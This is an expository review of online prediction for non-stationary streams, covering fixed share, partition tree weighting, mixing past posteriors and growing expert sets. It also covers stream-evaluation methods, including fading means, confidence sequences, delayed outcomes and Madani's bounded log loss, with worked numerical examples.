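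The average over possible change times gives the observed sequence a probability of at least the prior probability of any one set of change times multiplied by the sequence's probability given those times. Its total log loss therefore exceeds that of a predictor that restarts at those times by at most minus the log of their prior probability.

With a constant hazard h and m changes in T steps, this extra loss is at most

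m ln(1/h) + (T − 1 − m) ln(1/(1 − h)).

For three changes in 1,000 steps, the bound is 23.8 nats if the hazard h is 0.01. The best value of h is 3/999, or about 0.003, which lowers the bound to 20.4 nats. Setting h more than three times too high therefore raises the bound by only 3.4 nats.

The guarantee holds for every stream, including one that changes gradually. But it only compares the average with a predictor that restarts a few times, and such a predictor may do badly on gradual change.

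### Switching between experts with fixed share

A mixture can also switch between different kinds of predictors, which are called experts in this literature. The experts might be ten decaying averages with different learning rates, where those with high rates do best just after a change and those with low rates do best in a long stable period.

If the mixture only multiplied each expert's weight by the probability it gave the latest item, it would adapt too slowly. Suppose that for 100 steps, one expert gives every item twice the probability that another does. The second expert's weight falls by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ relative to the first. If their roles then reverse, the second expert takes another 100 steps to regain its original relative weight.

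Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, prevent this with an update called fixed share. Let v_i be the weight of expert i before an item arrives, and p_i the probability the expert gave that item. For N experts, the update is

u_i = v_i p_i / (v₁p₁ + ... + v_N p_N),

new v_i = (1 − α)u_i + α/N.

The first line is Bayes' rule. The second redistributes a fraction α of the total weight equally among the experts. With ten experts and α = 0.003, no weight falls below 0.0003, so an expert that starts giving items twice the probability that the current leader gives them overtakes it in about 12 steps.

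Vovk recognised in 1999 that fixed share is also Bayesian averaging over sequences that name one expert for each step. In the prior, the first expert is equally likely to be any of the N. At each later step, the sequence keeps the same expert with probability 1 − α and otherwise draws one at random from all N. There are Nᵀ possible sequences over T steps, but the update needs only N weights because the next choice depends only on the current expert.

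A sequence with m switches has a prior probability of at least

(1/N) × (α/N)ᵐ × (1 − α)ᵀ⁻¹⁻ᵐ.

Taking minus the log gives a bound on the regret against the best such sequence. Mourtada and Maillard (2017), in *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts*, show that α = m/(T − 1) minimises it, and the bound is then

(m + 1) ln N + (T − 1) H(m/(T − 1)),

where H(x) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x) is the binary entropy in nats. The first term is the cost of not knowing which experts to use, and the second is the cost of not knowing when to switch. With 10 experts, 3 switches and 1,000 steps, the terms are 9.2 and 20.4 nats, for a total of about 29.6, or 0.03 nats per step.

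There is little room left for improvement. An equal mixture of all sequences with three switches would have a bound of about 28.1 nats, but implementing it directly would require tracking more than a trillion sequences.

Choosing the best α requires knowing the number of steps and switches in advance. Mourtada and Maillard also analyse a version with α = 1/t at step t, which needs neither. If the three switches come at steps 251, 501 and 751, its bound is 34.5 nats. This version suits streams in which changes become rarer. In an endless stream that keeps changing at the same rate, the penalty for timing each switch would keep growing, reaching 13.8 nats at step 1,000,000. With a fixed α of 0.003 and a switch every 333 steps, the penalty is about 6.8 nats per switch, however old the stream is.

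Another option is to learn α from the data. Bousquet, in *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-Line Shifting Algorithms*, shows that this adds only about ½ ln T to the loss, the same as estimating a coin's probability of heads. But the method's memory grows with the number of experts times the length of the stream.

Fixed share can't correct a fault common to all its experts. For example, if every expert gives a new item probability 0, so does the mixture. It also applies one set of weights to whole forecasts, so it can't favor a fast-adapting expert for one item and a slow one for another, whereas DYAL has a separate rate for each item.

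### Partition tree weighting

The changepoint recursion may need a separate hypothesis for every past step. *Partition Tree Weighting* (Veness, White and colleagues, 2012) saves memory by restricting where changes can occur. Its prior gives probability 1/2 to no change in the stream and 1/2 to a split in the middle, and the same rule applies to each half, down to single items.

Let ρ be the probability that some base predictor gives to a block of items when it starts afresh at the beginning of the block. The probability of a block under the mixture is then

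½ × ρ(whole block) + ½ × (mixture's probability of first half) × (mixture's probability of second half).

For example, if the base predictor is the coin predictor with the forecast (r + 1)/(n + 2), the sequence A, A, B, B has probability 1/30 without a change. For the half A, A, the mixture averages 1/3 (no division) and 1/4 (a division between the two As), which gives 7/24. By symmetry, B, B has the same probability. The whole sequence therefore has probability ½ × 1/30 + ½ × (7/24)² = 0.059, nearly twice that of the coin predictor alone. Hypotheses with a change in the middle contribute 72% of this total.

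The mixture covers 458,330 ways to divide a stream of 32 items. Many of them share the same blocks, so for a stream of T items the predictor needs only about log₂ T copies of the base predictor at any time, or about 20 for a million items. Frans Willems's earlier method, which averages over every possible set of change times, takes time proportional to the square of the stream's length.

The saving makes the penalty for a change depend on where it falls. In a stream of 1,024 items, a change just before item 513, exactly in the middle, has a penalty of 3 bits (2.1 nats). A change one step later has a penalty of 19 bits (13.2 nats), because the prior can represent it only by cutting the stream into 11 blocks: items 1–512, 513, 514, 515–516, 517–520 and so on. With a constant hazard suited to one change, the penalty would be 7.9 nats in either case. In practice, the mixture can approximate the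 later change by one a step earlier, so the penalty is 2.1 nats plus the loss from putting one item in the wrong block.

For three changes at arbitrary times in 1,000 steps, the general bound is 88 bits, or 61 nats, plus the extra loss from learning afresh in up to 44 blocks. Not knowing in advance that the stream has 1,000 steps would add at most 4 nats. Veness and colleagues nevertheless report that the method did better than the other fast methods in all their experiments.

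### Distributions that return

Fixed share treats an expert that was excellent last week the same as one that has never been good. When a stream alternates between a few distributions, remembering which experts did well before would be better. Yoav Freund posed this as an open problem for cases where the best expert keeps switching within a small pool.

*Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors* (Bousquet and Warmuth, 2002) changes only the second line of fixed share. It distributes the fraction α in proportion to the experts' weights at earlier steps, instead of equally among all experts. The simplest version uses the average of all past weights. Another gives more influence to recent steps, and a step's influence falls in proportion to how long ago it was. As a result, an expert that once dominated keeps a higher weight than one that never did, and recovers faster.

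They tested this with 20,000 simulated experts over 1,400 steps. The best expert changed every 200 steps, in the order 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 1, 2. Outcomes were 0 or 1, and the loss was the squared error. The best expert lost 0.0075 per step on average and the others 0.083. A mixture without sharing stayed with expert 1 throughout. Fixed share recovered after every switch, taking about equally long each time. The new update recovered faster whenever an earlier expert became best again.

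With a single switch, there was no earlier expert to return to, and the two updates performed identically. In a longer run that cycled through ten experts, fixed share did slightly better during the first cycle, when every expert was new, and worse in the later ones. Bousquet and Warmuth also alternated stretches of 200 steps for one expert with stretches of 50 for another. Fixed share never switched to the second expert, because the short stretches ended before that expert's weight had recovered. With the new update, the second expert's weight started each short stretch a little higher, and after five of them it could recover in time.

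These results come from artificial streams that suit the method, with parameters set from the true number of switches and the true pool size. The worst-case bounds are less favourable. For an experiment with the dimensions of the first one, but under log loss, the bound is 108 nats for fixed share, 112 for the average of past weights and 118 for the version that favours recent steps. Remembering avoids the loss from finding an expert again among 20,000, but the bounds also include loss from finding the right past moment to return to. With a million experts, remembering avoids more loss, and the bound is 124 nats for the average of past weights and 135 for fixed share.

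The update records which experts did well, but those experts must still predict well when their weights rise again. If a user programs on weekdays and writes a thesis at weekends, a fast-decaying average loses the weekday command frequencies over the weekend, so raising its weight on Monday doesn't restore its old forecasts. The mixture would need an expert that had stored those frequencies.

### Letting new experts enter

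A predictor could save a copy of its item frequencies every Friday and add the copy to the mixture as a new expert. Mourtada and Maillard study mixtures of this kind, in which new experts may enter at any step and nobody knows in advance how many will.

A new expert has no record on which to base its weight. One solution is to treat it as if it had made the same forecasts as the mixture before it entered. Under log loss, its weight relative to the whole mixture then stays the same until it starts making its own forecasts. If all experts have equal prior weights, a fifth expert joining four others starts with a fifth of the total weight, and the weights of the others fall to four fifths of their previous values. From the new expert's entry onwards, the mixture's loss exceeds that expert's by at most ln M, where M is the number of experts that have entered by the end. For 100 experts, this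 bound is about 4.6 nats.

The changepoint recursion is a special case under log loss, because a restarted predictor enters at every step. Giving each new predictor an equal share of the weight, instead of a fixed fraction h, removes the need to guess the hazard. For changes at steps 251, 501 and 751 out of 1,000, the bound is then 25.3 nats, compared with 20.4 nats for the best h.

A second algorithm also competes with sequences that switch back to experts already in the mixture. With equal prior weights and a sharing rate of 1/t, its regret is at most

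(m + 1) ln M + (r + 1) ln T,

where r is the number of switches to experts that were already present. With 10 experts, 3 switches and 1,000 steps, the bound is 16.1 nats if every switch is to a newcomer and 36.8 if every switch is to an older expert. Switching to a newcomer is cheaper because its arrival already marks the time of the switch.

A third algorithm, for streams that return to a small pool of experts, keeps two weights for each expert, one awake and one asleep. The asleep version is scored as if it had made the mixture's forecasts, so it doesn't lose weight during periods when the expert would have forecast badly. When the expert becomes useful again, weight moves from the asleep version to the awake one. In the weekday example, the saved Friday frequencies could keep their weight over the weekend by being asleep.

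All three algorithms need memory and time proportional to the number of experts present. If a new expert enters every week for years, someone has to decide which ones to delete, and the guarantees don't cover an expert after it is deleted.

### Memory and unbounded item sets

The methods make different assumptions about change, and their memory use grows at different rates. The table leaves out the memory needed to store each expert's item counts.

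| Method | Streams it suits | What someone must set | Memory after t steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changepoint recursion | Abrupt changes to unrelated distributions | The hazard | Up to t hypotheses, usually far fewer with pruning |
| Fixed share | One of a fixed set of experts does well at any time | The experts and α | N weights |
| Partition tree weighting | Long stable periods | The base predictor | About log₂ t copies of the base predictor |
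| Mixing past weights | The same few experts keep returning | The experts and α | 2N weights for the simple average, Nt for the other version, or about N log t with an approximation |
| Growing sets of experts | Useful experts appear over time | When to add experts | One or two weights per expert present |

The bounds on the extra loss from switching involve only the number of hypotheses or experts and their prior weights, not the number of possible items, so they remain valid when the list of items is infinite. Mourtada and Maillard use an infinite list to show that an extra loss of ln M is unavoidable. Suppose M experts agree until the last step, when each one predicts a different item with certainty. The mixture must give at least one of these items a probability of 1/M or less. If that item arrives, the mixture loses at least ln M, and the expert that predicted it loses nothing.

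However, the bounds only limit how much worse the mixture can do than its experts. Kieffer's limit still applies to the experts, so no choice of them can guarantee a low total loss for every distribution over infinitely many names. Veness and colleagues define their method for a finite list. Their bound relative to the base predictor doesn't depend on the length of the list, but their bound relative to the true probabilities requires a bound on the base predictor's excess loss in each stable period, and no such bound holds for all distributions over an infinite list. The finite-list bounds of Jia and colleagues include a factor of the square root of the number of items, which grows without limit, so they give no guarantee for an infinite list.

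A much larger mixture has a broader guarantee in theory. Frey and colleagues describe an approach due to Marcus Hutter that averages over every probability law a computer program can calculate, including laws that change over time. Even when infinitely many items are possible, the average excess log loss per step shrinks in proportion to 1/T, so the total excess stays bounded, although the bound depends on the law and can be enormous. This doesn't contradict Kieffer, because no program can calculate a distribution on which this mixture fails. Nobody can run the mixture, and Frey and colleagues present it as a theoretical illustration.

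### Neural networks trained to track changes

Genewein, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind (2023) tested whether neural networks could learn this kind of averaging without being programmed to do it. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, they trained several kinds of network on sequences of 256 zeros and ones, in which the probability of a 1 jumped at times the networks had to infer. The networks' parameters stayed fixed after training, so a network could adapt to a new sequence only through its memory of the earlier items.

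If a random process first chooses the change times and probabilities and then generates a sequence, the distribution of sequences is a Bayesian mixture. Because log loss is strictly proper, a network with the lowest possible expected loss would make the same forecasts as this mixture. It was not known whether real networks could represent such a solution, or whether training would find it.

Each condition had 10,000 test sequences. When the change times followed the partition tree prior, the best networks nearly matched partition tree weighting, except for a simple recurrent network that did slightly worse. When the change times followed the prior of Willems's method, every network matched that method almost exactly. When changes came at regular intervals, the networks learned to anticipate them and did as well as a predictor that was given the change times.

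The networks' assumptions came from their training data. Genewein and colleagues took the networks trained on the partition tree prior and tested them on data with stable periods of random length. These networks did slightly better than partition tree weighting, but the ones that had imitated it most closely seemed to gain the least. On sequences of up to 4,096 items, all the networks fell further behind partition tree weighting, though none failed completely. This matters for an endless stream, which will eventually be longer than any training sequence.

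The experiment covered only two possible items, and the networks have no formal guarantees like those for the mixtures they imitate. Genewein and colleagues expected the result to extend to richer distributions but called this speculative. For real data, they also had no exact Bayesian answer to compare the networks with. Later work has also used recurrent networks for sequence prediction, and Frey and colleagues cite two examples from signal processing (Ghosh et al., 2024; Qin et al., 2025).

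## Following a predictor's performance over time

The bounds for mixtures limit the total loss over a whole stream. Someone running a predictor on a live stream also wants to know how good its forecasts are now and whether they have recently become worse. One can estimate both from the losses recorded at each step, but the estimates depend on how one averages the losses.

### Three averages of one record

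Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation*, use a stream of eight items as a running example. The predictor names one item per step and is wrong at steps 3 and 7. If an error counts as a loss of 1, the record is 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. There are three common ways to average it, and all of them work for log loss too:

- The cumulative mean divides the sum of all losses so far by the number of steps.
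- The sliding-window mean averages only the last w losses.
- The fading mean gives a loss from i steps ago the weight αⁱ, where the fading factor α is between 0 and 1, and divides by the sum of the weights.

The fading mean is S/N, and only S and N need to be stored. At each step, the assessor multiplies both by α, then adds the new loss to S and 1 to N.

| Step | Loss | Cumulative mean | Last four steps | Fading mean, α = 0.5 |
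|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

At step 7, the cumulative mean is 2/7, or 0.29. The window covers steps 4 to 7, which contain one error, so its mean is 0.25. This is the same as at step 6, because the old error leaves the window as the new one enters. For the fading mean, S is 1 + 0.5⁴ = 1.06 and N is 1.98, so the mean is 0.54.

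A fading factor of α = 0.5 is far too low for practical use. If the losses are independent, a fading mean varies as much as a plain average of (1 + α)/(1 − α) losses, which is 3 losses for α = 0.5 and 99 for α = 0.98. An error rate from 1,000 independent steps has a 95% margin of up to about 3 percentage points, and reducing it to 1 point takes 10,000.

### What each average is good for

The cumulative mean loss measures performance over the whole stream, and multiplying it by the number of steps gives the total loss. It is a poor guide to current performance because it always includes the forecasts made while the predictor was still learning. Suppose a predictor's loss is 3 nats per step for its first 500 steps and 1.5 from then on. Its cumulative mean is 2.25 after 1,000 steps and does not come within 0.1 of the current loss until step 7,500. The mean over a 500-step window is 1.5 from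 step 1,000 onwards.

The cumulative mean is just as slow to show that a predictor has become worse. If a predictor's error rate is 20% for 10,000 steps and then doubles, the cumulative mean is still only 21% after 500 more steps. By then, the mean over the last 1,000 steps is 30%, and a fading mean with a factor of 0.998, which has about the same variance, is 33%. A change detector that monitors the cumulative mean can therefore miss the change altogether.

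Choosing between a window and a fading factor involves much the same trade-offs here as it does inside a predictor. A window's mean can jump when an old burst of errors drops out, even if the predictor's current performance hasn't changed. Under log loss, an item that was given probability 0.0001 adds 9.2 nats, which raises the mean of a 100-step window by 0.09 for exactly 100 steps. The fading mean changes more smoothly and uses less memory. In a test by Prati and de Faria, a window of 100,000 steps took about 16 megabytes and the fading version about one kilobyte, while their speeds were similar.

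None of these averages shows why performance changed. Prati and de Faria simulated a classifier that always recognised 85% of positive cases and 85% of negative ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of positive cases found with the share of alarms that are correct, dropped from 0.85 to 0.36 when positive cases fell from half of the stream to 5%. Log loss has a similar problem, because it rises both when the predictor gets worse and when a user starts more varied work. Comparing the predictor with a second one on the same stream helps to separate these two causes.

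### Periodic holdout and parallel copies

In a periodic holdout evaluation, the assessor tests the predictor at intervals on a separate set of observations and doesn't score it in between. Each test measures only the predictor's current performance, so earlier mistakes don't lower later scores. But the test set has to represent the current distribution, so the assessor must keep replacing it in a changing stream, and the tests can't detect a change that begins and ends between them. Haug, Tramountani and Kasneci (2022), in *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams*, recommend this method only if both the distribution and the predictor are known to be stable.

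That condition rarely holds in an open-ended stream. Holdout tests also overstate a predictor's errors on new items. If a command first appears in the test set and then recurs ten times there, a predictor that can't learn during the test fails on all eleven occurrences. In normal operation, it might have failed on only the first one or two.

A prequential run has a different weakness, which is that it produces only one model. Bifet, de Francisci Morales and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient online evaluation of big data stream classifiers*, point out that the assessor then can't compute the statistical significance of results in real time. They propose running several copies of the model in parallel. Haug and colleagues describe three ways to divide the stream among the copies:

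- Cross-validation tests one randomly chosen copy at each step and trains all the others.
- Split-validation trains one randomly chosen copy and tests all the others.
- Bootstrap validation draws a random whole number for each copy from a Poisson distribution. A copy that draws 0 takes the test, and a copy that draws 3 trains on the observation three times.

These schemes change the performance they measure. Under split-validation with ten copies, each copy trains on only a tenth of the stream, so it trains on an item with probability 0.01 about once every 1,000 steps and learns much more slowly than a predictor trained on the whole stream. Cross-validation has much less of this effect because it withholds only a tenth of the items from each copy. Under both schemes, all the copies run on the same stream, so the spread of their scores shows how much the result depends on which items a copy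 trained on, but not how the method would do on another user's commands.

Haug and colleagues recommend prequential evaluation in general, and cross-validation with parallel copies of the predictor when an assessor needs significance tests and can spare the extra computation. Prati and de Faria (2026) also start from prequential evaluation, with a window or fading factor.

Published figures can still be hard to compare. Haug and colleagues collected the accuracies that five papers had reported for the same standard decision tree. On Covertype, a data set of forest types, the figures ranged from 66.8% to 80.3%. On Electricity, a record of whether an electricity market's price was up or down, they ranged from 75.4% to 79.2%. Haug and colleagues attribute the differences to the evaluation strategies and to the unspecified behaviour of data streams.

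### The repeat-last-item baseline

An accuracy of 79% on Electricity would mean little without a baseline. Prices tend to stay up or down for a while, so a rule that repeats the last label scores highly.

Suppose two labels are equally common in the long run, and each label is the same as the previous one with probability 0.9. A predictor that uses only overall frequencies is right half the time, while one that repeats the last label is right 90% of the time. A method with 80% accuracy does much better than the frequency predictor but makes twice as many errors as the repeat-last rule. For log loss, the repeat-last baseline should give the last label a probability of 0.9 instead of 1, to avoid infinite losses. Its average loss is then 0.33 nats per step, compared with 0.69 for the frequency predictor. A method that averages 0.45 uses some of the dependence between successive labels but is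 still worse than the repeat-last baseline.

Žliobaitė, Bifet and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation methods and decision theory for classification of streaming data*, warn that accuracy can also be misleading when used to judge change detectors on such data. A detector that raises constant false alarms makes its predictor start afresh each time, with only the latest labels to learn from. On a stream with long runs, the predictor then behaves much like the repeat-last rule and may score well, even though the alarms are worthless. Žliobaitė and colleagues propose a combined measure that accounts for the dependence between successive labels, and recommend it as the main measure for classifying streaming data.

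The baseline is harder to beat on some streams than on others, so an assessor has to run it to find out how demanding it is. In the ten-command example, no command is the same as the one before it, so repeating the last command would have been wrong every time.

Dependence also makes an average less precise than it seems. Even when the forecasts are correct, losses can come in runs, because some stretches of a stream are harder to predict than others. Prati and de Faria show that this multiplies the variance of a fading mean by

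κ = 1 + 2(αρ₁ + α²ρ₂ + α³ρ₃ + ...),

where ρ_d is the correlation between losses d steps apart. They measured κ with α = 0.98 for classifiers whose training had ended. It was 1.04 on a record of airline delays and 8.8 on Electricity. A mean that should have been as precise as one from 99 independent losses was therefore only as precise as one from 11. For an error rate of 20%, the standard error would rise from 4 percentage points to 12. Some of this may be real change in the error rate, which the calculation can't separate from chance.

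### When outcomes arrive late or never

A bank may need weeks to confirm a fraud, and if it rejects a loan application, it never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. The assessor's record therefore has gaps, which Prati and de Faria describe with a mask. The outcome of forecast k counts as known at step t only if it eventually arrives and its delay Δ satisfies k + Δ ≤ t.

The simplest approach is to average over the known outcomes. If the delays have nothing to do with the forecasts or the outcomes, this average is merely out of date. It can be badly wrong if the predictor's own decisions determine which outcomes become known. Suppose a predictor flags 80 of 100 frauds and approves the other 20. The bank learns the outcome of every approved transaction but investigates only a tenth of the flagged ones. It then knows of about 28 frauds, 8 of them flagged, so the predictor seems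 to have caught 29% of frauds instead of 80%.

When an outcome is missing, Prati and de Faria use the predictor's own probabilities for the possible items in its place. They first calibrate these probabilities against the outcomes that have arrived. When the real outcome arrives, it replaces the probabilities.

In their eight-step example, only the outcome of step 5 is known among the last four steps by step 8. The outcomes of steps 6 and 8 will arrive later, and nobody will ever check step 7. The stand-in gives the predicted item a probability of 3/4, so each missing outcome counts as a quarter of an error, and the estimated error rate is 0.75/4, or 0.19. The true rate is 0.25, and using only the one known outcome gives 0. Once the outcomes of steps 6 and 8 arrive and show that both forecasts were correct, the estimate for the same four steps falls to 0.06. This is further from the true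 rate because the only error is in the unchecked forecast at step 7.

In simulations where the system investigated a tenth of flagged cases and outcomes arrived immediately, averaging over the known outcomes put the share of positive cases caught 43 percentage points too low. Using stand-ins reduced the error to about 1 point. They also reduced the error from 43 points to 1 on 284,807 real card transactions with simulated investigations. When outcomes also arrived about 300 steps late, an error of 14 points remained. In simulations where every outcome arrived but positive ones took much longer, the simple average was almost exactly right, and using stand-ins introduced an error of about 5 points.

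The method depends heavily on calibration. When the fraud predictor's raw probabilities stood in for missing outcomes, the estimated F1 score was 0.95, but the true score was 0.01. The predictor had flagged every transaction with a missing outcome and given those transactions high probabilities of fraud, so the estimate counted most of the flags as correct. If delays are longer than the window, the estimate consists entirely of stand-ins.

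These results concern classifiers with a fixed list of classes. In an open-ended stream, a stand-in would also need a well-calibrated new-item probability. With log loss, the provisional loss would be the entropy of the predictor's own forecast, so overconfidence would make it too low. If a predictor gives cd a probability of 0.99, its provisional loss is 0.06 nats, treating all other items as one outcome, but if the true probability is 0.7, its expected loss is 1.39 nats. Averaging only up to the latest step for which every outcome has arrived gives an older figure that doesn't rely on the predictor's confidence.

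### Comparing two predictors without assuming stationarity

If two predictors forecast the same stream, the difference between their scores at each step shows which did better, but the average difference may still be due to luck. An ordinary 95% confidence interval accounts for luck only at one sample size, fixed in advance. Someone assessing a live stream checks again after every step, and each check is another chance of a false result. If the predictors are equally good, an assessor who stops as soon as an interval excludes zero will eventually report a difference. Prati and de Faria found a similar effect with drift alarms. On streams that didn't change, a threshold meant for single checks raised at least one false alarm in 8% to 68% of runs, depending on the fading factor.

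*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) solves this problem with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with one for each step. With a probability of at least 95%, all the intervals contain the quantities they estimate. An assessor can therefore check the sequence after every step and stop at any time, for any reason.

The quantity to estimate at step t is the expected score difference at each step, given everything that preceded that step's outcome, averaged over all steps so far. This average can change as the stream changes. Choe and Ramdas don't assume that the stream is stationary or that its items are independent, and the outcome probabilities may depend on the forecasts.

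Their basic version requires score differences between −1 and 1, which holds for the two-outcome Brier score that they use. Let e_i be the observed difference at step i minus its expected value. Given the past, e_i averages 0, so for any positive number λ the quantity

exp[λ(e₁ + ... + e_t) − λ²t/2]

behaves like the capital of a sceptic whose bets are at best fair, so the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. As long as it stays below 20, the sum of the e_i stays below (ln 20)/λ + λt/2. One value of λ gives a tight limit only around one time, so Choe and Ramdas average the capital over many values, both positive and negative. The 95% interval is then the observed average difference plus or minus

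(1/t) √[(t + ρ) ln((t + ρ)/(0.0025ρ))],

where the assessor chooses ρ in advance to make the interval narrow at the times of most interest. With ρ = 100, the margin is 0.096 after 1,000 steps and 0.033 after 10,000. Under the same assumptions, an interval that is valid for only one look has margins of 0.086 and 0.027, so permission to look at every step costs little.

A second version uses the variance of the observed differences and is often much narrower, especially when the two predictors usually give similar forecasts. Choe and Ramdas used it to compare FiveThirtyEight, a forecasting website, with Las Vegas betting odds on 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019. From about the 10,000th game, the interval showed that the betting odds had the better average Brier score.

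Choe and Ramdas estimate the average difference because a test of whether one predictor is ever better can mislead. In one of their examples, a forecaster scores 0.1 better than a rival on Sundays and 1 worse on every other day. With enough data, the test will correctly reject the claim that this forecaster is never better, even though the forecaster is worse by 0.84 on average.

An average over the whole past also reacts slowly. If one predictor is better by 0.02 for 10,000 steps and the other is then better by the same amount, the average difference doesn't change sign until after step 20,000. To detect such a change sooner, the assessor can start a new confidence sequence at a time chosen in advance. But starting many sequences and reporting only the most striking one brings back the problem of repeated looks.

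Log loss doesn't fit the method directly because it has no upper limit. Choe and Ramdas suggest capping it, which makes it improper, or using a normalised version when there are two outcomes. Another option is the betting test described earlier, with one predictor as the sceptic. The sceptic's capital is then the ratio of the two predictors' probabilities for the whole sequence. *Anytime valid and asymptotically efficient inference driven by predictive recursion* (Dixit and Martin, 2024) builds tests on this kind of ratio, but its method assumes independent draws from one distribution.

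However, a high ratio is evidence that the first predictor's probabilities are wrong, not that the second predictor, the sceptic, is better. Suppose the command ls has a true probability of 0.94 at every step. The first predictor gives it 0.90 and has an expected loss of 0.24 nats, while the second gives it 0.98 and has an expected loss of 0.25 nats. If the first 55 commands are all ls, which has a 3% chance of happening, the ratio reaches 108 in favour of the second predictor, even though its expected loss is higher.

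## Scoring rare and new items without infinite loss

As the ten commands showed, a predictor's average log loss becomes infinite if it gives a probability of 0 to even one item that arrives. Very small probabilities can also distort a comparison. Suppose 50 of a user's 1,000 commands are typing errors. One predictor gives each error a probability of 10⁻⁴ and another gives it 10⁻⁸, so the errors put the second predictor 461 nats behind. Even if the second predictor does better by 0.3 nats on each of the other 950 commands, its total loss is still higher.

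*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the logarithmic rule for assessors who care about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities. Madani's predictors target only salient items, so this difference does not matter for them.

The loss is easy to bound when the possible outcomes are known. In a proof for two outcomes, *Logistic Regression* (2018) keeps every forecast between δ and 1 − δ. If δ is 0.01, no loss exceeds 4.61 nats, and lowering a forecast from 1 to 0.99 adds only 0.01 nats to the loss. A fixed minimum doesn't work for an open-ended stream, because at most 100 items can have a probability of at least 0.01 at the same time.

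### Madani's bounded log loss

Madani changes both the forecast and the scoring rule. Before scoring a forecast, the assessor drops every probability below 0.01. If the rest sum to more than 0.99, the assessor scales them down so that they sum to 0.99, then drops any that have fallen below 0.01. Every forecast therefore leaves at least 0.01 of the probability unassigned.

A separate program, the referee, counts how often each item has occurred. It marks an arriving item as rare if the item has occurred at most twice so far. The loss then depends on the forecast and the referee's mark. For the forecast A 0.55, B 0.2, which leaves 0.25 unassigned, the three cases are:

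- **The forecast lists the item.** The loss is minus the log of the item's probability. If A occurs, this is −ln 0.55 = 0.60 nats.
- **The forecast doesn't list the item, and the referee marks it as rare.** The loss is minus the log of the unassigned probability, −ln 0.25 = 1.39 nats.
- **The forecast doesn't list the item, and the referee doesn't mark it as rare.** The loss is −ln 0.01 = 4.61 nats, the maximum.

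Madani's text and pseudocode differ slightly on what "so far" means. According to the text, a predictor should have a probability ready for an item's third occurrence. The pseudocode checks the count before adding the new occurrence, so it still marks the third one as rare.

The smallest probability that counts and the smallest unassigned remainder are both 0.01. If the remainder had to be at least 0.05, a predictor would lose at most 3.00 nats when an unlisted item occurred, but 3.91 nats when an item it had correctly forecast at 0.02 occurred, so it would do better to leave that item out. If the minimum remainder were below 0.01, the maximum loss would be higher, and predictors would lose more for omitting items that the filter would have removed anyway.

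### Why the rule is only nearly proper

Suppose the true probabilities are 0.78 for A and 0.02 for B, one-off items make up the other 0.20, and a perfect referee marks only the one-off items as rare. Forecasting the true probabilities then has an expected loss of 0.594 nats. Madani points out that forecasting 0.80 for A and leaving out B lowers it to 0.588.

The cap on the loss causes this. Leaving out B raises the loss from 3.91 to 4.61 nats when B occurs, which adds 0.014 nats to the expected loss. Moving B's probability to A slightly lowers the loss each time A occurs, which reduces the expected loss by 0.020 nats.

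The best forecast spreads the probability of an omitted item over everything else in proportion, including the unassigned remainder. Leaving out an item with probability p then lowers the expected loss if

−(1 − p) ln(1 − p) > p ln(p/0.01).

The left side is the loss saved when anything else occurs, and the right side is the extra loss when the item occurs. The two sides are equal when p is about 0.027, and Madani proves that the best forecast never omits an item with p above this value.

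If the omitted items have a total probability of z, the best forecast multiplies every other probability by 1/(1 − z). When items with probabilities below 0.027 make up a tenth of the stream, the other forecasts are at most about 11% too high. The omitted items' forecasts are distorted most, because they drop to 0.

The distortion can be much larger if nearly all the items are uncommon. If 1,000 items each have a probability of 0.001 and the referee marks none of them as rare, the filter removes all the true probabilities, so forecasting them gives a loss of 4.61 nats at every step. Giving 33 of the items a probability of 0.03 each lowers the expected loss to 4.57, although these forecasts are 30 times too high. Madani shows that if the referee marks every item with a true probability of 0.01 or less as rare, no probability in the best forecast is more than about 3.1 times too high.

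These bounds apply only to the forecast with the lowest expected loss. Another forecast may be further from the truth and still score better than the truth does.

A different design would be exactly proper. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) describes a method for survival times known only up to a cut-off, which keeps the forecast unchanged up to the cut-off, merges all later times into one outcome, and applies a proper rule to the result. *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) gives conditions under which scores restricted to part of the range remain proper.

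For a stream, an assessor could fix a list of familiar items before each step and treat everything else as one outcome. The log loss would still be infinite if a listed item occurred after a predictor gave it probability 0. Capping the loss would mean it was no longer strictly proper, because log loss is the only strictly proper local rule for three or more outcomes.

### Where the average misleads

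An empty forecast leaves a probability of 1 unassigned, so its loss is 0 whenever the referee marks the arriving item as rare, as it does for every item at the start of a stream. The table shows the total bounded loss of three predictors on the ten commands under both versions of the referee.

| Predictor | Third occurrence not marked as rare | Third occurrence marked as rare |
|---|---|---|
| Always forecasts nothing | 9.21 | 4.61 |
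| Queues of three counters | 6.12 | 6.12 |
| Relative frequencies | 24.51 | 24.51 |

Relative frequencies now have a finite loss, but they do badly because they leave only the compulsory 0.01 probability for new commands. Under the more lenient referee, the predictor that never forecasts anything does best, with a single loss of 4.61 nats when ls occurs for the fourth time.

This advantage disappears on a longer stream with common items, because the empty forecast then loses 4.61 nats at nearly every step. Without a referee, the advantage could last indefinitely. *Analyzing and Improving Statistical Language Models for Speech Recognition* considers models that treat all unknown words as one symbol. A model with an empty vocabulary can assign this symbol probability 1 and get a perfect score.

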